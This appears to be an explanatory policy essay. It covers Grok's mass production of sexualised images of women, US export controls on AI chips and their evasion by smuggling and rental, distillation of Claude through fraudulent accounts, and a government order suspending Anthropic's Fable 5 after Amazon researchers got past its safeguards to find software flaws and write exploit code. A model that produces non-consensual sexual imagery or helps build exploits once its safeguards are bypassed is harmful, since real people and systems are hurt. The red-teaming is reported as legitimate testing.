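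With a sample that large, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more, because many of the images showed people in bikinis or underwear and some may have been made with consent. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million, counting only images of women over nine days.

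X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and two days later X added safeguards against undressing people. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. ISD found more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November and the end of March, most of them from late December to 11 January. It counted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time the weekly rate was around 95% below its peak. By then Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling the requests on X.

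Public anger, the national bans and the investigation all came within days of each other, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change regulators caused. The change was also incomplete. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November, and OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Virginia alleges people could still make such images with Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes.

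Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) announced on 14 October that the regulator would concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had made no findings by then. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X added its safeguards long before it faced any such fine, but many nudify sites ignore the law.

Nudify sites were easy to find before Grok offered the feature, and many gave new users free images. Grok still produced millions of sexualised images within days, which suggests that many people who would not seek out a nudify site will make such an image when a familiar product offers it. Virginia says most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent this. Those safeguards probably prevented a great deal of abuse, though they did not stop people who were already using nudify sites.

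The 3 million images don't measure how much abuse those safeguards prevent in normal times. Publicity attracted people who wanted to try the feature, and some users wanted to humiliate a woman in public replies, which they couldn't do on a nudify site. Some users may also have moved to nudify sites after X added its safeguards. ISD gives only average traffic for December to March, so its figures can't show whether visits rose after 14 January.

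## Export controls on AI chips and AI models

A nudify site can run on a few ordinary graphics chips, but building frontier models takes many thousands of the best ones. American law does not bind the Chinese government or most Chinese AI companies, but the United States can limit how much computing power they buy because its law binds Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips.

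### Why chips are a chokepoint and weights are not

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, three companies supply most of the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with influence over these companies can affect almost the whole supply.

Developers also need chips in large numbers. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a year takes about 8,000 Nvidia H100s, so smuggling one into China supplies very little of what a developer needs. Stealing a model's weights takes only one copy, which works as well as the original. The 320 billion parameters of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 would take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive.

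Export controls on chips can be useful even if some chips get through, because stopping half of them removes about half of the computing power, but a single theft can completely defeat controls on model weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a developer has published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

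### The American rules since 2022

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. They set limits on a chip's processing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to China legally. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

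A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the export licensing system, closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. As with the 40-bit limit on encryption, companies knew from a fixed threshold how good a product they could still sell.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
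| October 2022 | Licences for sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Controls cover the A800 and H800, and sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world and to some model weights |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | The government stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule |
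| August 2025 | The government licenses H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | The government considers sales of better chips, such as the H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies |

Changes in 2025 and early 2026 mostly loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for certain chips. Conditions published in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. The buyer also had to check who was using the chips remotely.

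The government also suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies owned by those on it, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A Chinese company on the blacklist could therefore buy through a subsidiary that was not on it, at least where no other control applied.

### How many chips smugglers moved

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the study relied on press reports and other public evidence of a trade that its participants try to hide.

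If Chinese companies would have bought 600,000 of Nvidia's best chips that year without the controls, smuggling replaced about 2% of the lost sales at the low end of the estimates, 23% at the median and 50% if smugglers moved 300,000 chips. Actual leakage was higher because Chinese developers could also buy weaker chips legally and rent better ones abroad.

A newer estimate is much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. That is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips if each chip and its share of the server use 1.4 to 2 kilowatts. The total rests partly on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells its supply data to subscribers, but some of the evidence is in public trade statistics.

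Taiwan records the country a server is shipped to, while China records the country where it was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures but an import from Taiwan in China's. China's figure for server imports from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for server exports to China. Ordinary servers, which need no licence, account for some of the gap. But the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips.

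Nanos and colleagues estimate this visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips. The researchers believe re-exports from the United States are an even larger source of chips.

Prosecutors have found much less smuggling than Grunewald and Fist estimate. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of their median estimate for one year. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that went to Malaysia.

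Prosecutions can still raise the price of smuggled chips by making established companies more careful. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. By November 2026, American politicians were examining Megaspeed, a company that had reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some chips from those deals may have gone to China.

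### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese developer could rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one. The chip stayed where the seller had legally sent it, and the developer sent it data and received the results over the internet. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the chip rules did not appear to cover such rentals. The AI Diffusion Rule had tried to restrict them, so the decision to drop that rule reopened the gap.

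In May 2026, the government reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company, even if it received them outside China. This requirement had applied since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). However, a Malaysian company could buy the chips itself and serve Chinese customers.

The November 2026 rule deals with this by controlling the chip instead of the rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the buyer will use the chips in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

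The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Those chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large order among several buildings.

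The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale.

Companies reacted to the rule within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and that banks paused loans for related projects. These reactions suggest that the rule will reduce rentals in those countries. The reactions also affect local customers with no ties to China. Chinese companies could still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

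### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work, though energy is not the main limit because China has plenty.

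This comparison leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so it doesn't measure China's total computing power. It also doesn't separate the controls on finished chips from those on chipmaking equipment. The equipment controls may matter more to Huawei, because they keep ASML's best machines out of Chinese factories.

Chinese developers have complained of shortages for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and that money had never been the company's problem. DeepSeek's technical paper on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less computing power in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin of Alibaba said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He added that serving existing customers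 took most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

Liang and Lin had little to gain from telling investors and customers that they could not get enough chips, although a developer whose model is behind may find it convenient to blame a shortage. An admission of weakness is also more credible in a technical paper than in a lobbying campaign.

Despite the chip shortage, China's best open-weight models are no more than a few months behind. The shortage probably limits how much AI Chinese companies can run more than it limits how capable their best model is. A government that wants thousands of AI agents searching for software flaws at once needs chips for all of them, so a shortage can reduce the scale of an attack even if the attacker has an excellent model.

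### Whether the controls help Huawei

Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chips. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the US export control system, lists night vision equipment, satellites and encryption among earlier cases in which buyers switched to other suppliers or foreign countries developed their own. He also rejects selling everywhere, because some of the technology would inevitably reach China and Russia. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

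DeepSeek's recent progress supports the critics. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek published the software it uses to run the model on these chips, which should make it easier for other companies to switch to them. Answering users' questions is generally less demanding than training a frontier model, so Huawei may replace Nvidia for that work well before it does for training.

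Chinese government policy also contributed to this progress. China had been subsidising its chip industry since long before 2022, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale. Some of the switch to Huawei would have happened without the controls.

Controls can also speed up the growth of a rival's chip industry and still leave the rival with less computing power for a long time. As an invented example, suppose that without controls China would import 80 units of computing power a year and make 10, and that its own output would grow by 10 units each year. With controls it imports only 20 units a year, but its output grows by 15 each year. China then starts with 30 units a year instead of 90, and takes 12 years to reach the 210 it would have had without controls. After that it gets more each year than it would have without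 them. This delay helps explain why people who expect the decisive advances within a few years tend to favour the controls more than people who expect a competition lasting decades.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company with too few chips can save some of the work by distillation. It sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already done the expensive research that made those answers good.

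In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using the outputs of its Claude models to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 words or parts of words, the total would be about 32 billion, or 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. That little data can't replace the main training, which still needs chips, but it can teach particular skills, such as programming, to a model that has already been trained.

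Chip rules do not prevent distillation, because someone copying a model needs only an account. Anthropic does not sell to China, so Chinese users reach its models through resellers and false identities, and the company has to find and close their accounts. It has a commercial reason to do so whatever the law requires. A government could instead require the company to get a licence before any foreigner uses its model. The United States tried this in June 2026, although its stated concern was hacking.

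### Eighteen days without two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against hacking requests. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, to look for flaws in their own and others' software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US and British governments helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

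Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Accounts differ on what happened after the government learned of this. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as describing the researchers' result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness that exposed minor flaws.

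On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, which NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes, required the company to get a licence before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents.

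Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available. Business customers faced the same difficulty, since many had connected Fable 5 to software that their foreign staff used. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to trace every tool that might automatically send requests to the models.

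On 23 June an American customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Three days later Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the whole order, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

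Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to warn it quickly about serious misuse.

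### Whether using a model is an export

The order depended on the unsettled legal question of whether a company exports anything when someone in Toronto queries a model that runs in Virginia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One lets the government put temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The government had often sent companies private letters requiring licences, for instance to stop chip sales to China, but never one that covered every foreigner in the world.

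Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export, but ordinary users never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control limited to weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might need to fix the problem.

American law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, that is a "deemed export" to China. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model is different, because the user sees an answer and not the technology that produced it. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access,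 which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power.

The government could answer that distillation lets users extract the technology bit by bit. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. Rozenshtein also raises the argument that some individual answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for blocking the whole model, which also answers questions on unrelated subjects such as tax law.

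No court decided the matter, because Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The appeal over encryption code also went undecided, after the government changed its rules in 2000. The November rule on chips applies to their sale, so it doesn't depend on whether remote use is an export. It also removed the control on model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

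### A control on the one company that obeyed

The order's benefit depended on whether Amazon's technique gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same attack code. If these results are right, anyone who wanted this help could have got it from another model, including a Chinese one outside the government's control, so leakage was close to 1.

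Sacks's account implies a greater danger, that the technique might have given users access to the abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5. If so, switching the model off would have delayed attackers, because no other public model offered those abilities. The published evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has published none.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. Because it couldn't check them, the order took the model away from both attackers and defenders. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost it for two weeks. Approved organisations got it back on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed off, and only then could they use it to prepare during the delay. The R Street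 Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which opposed the order, quotes a security researcher who called it "an own goal against us".

Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so some suspected it of singling the company out. Anthropic lost business to rivals whose models remained on sale, although it said those models could do the same things.

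The order changed how companies behaved. Anthropic strengthened a safeguard, and OpenAI limited the first release of its next models to trusted partners at the government's request. A threat of this kind works quickly on a company with offices, customers and staff in the United States. It may also discourage openness. Anthropic had submitted its model for testing, and Amazon's researchers had looked for weaknesses in it. A developer that expects to be shut down if testers find a weakness has less reason to invite testing.

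Anthropic itself wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models, with clear standards that apply to every frontier developer. Such a law would keep American developers from gaining an advantage over a rival that obeys. It would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 two months after Fable 5 returned.
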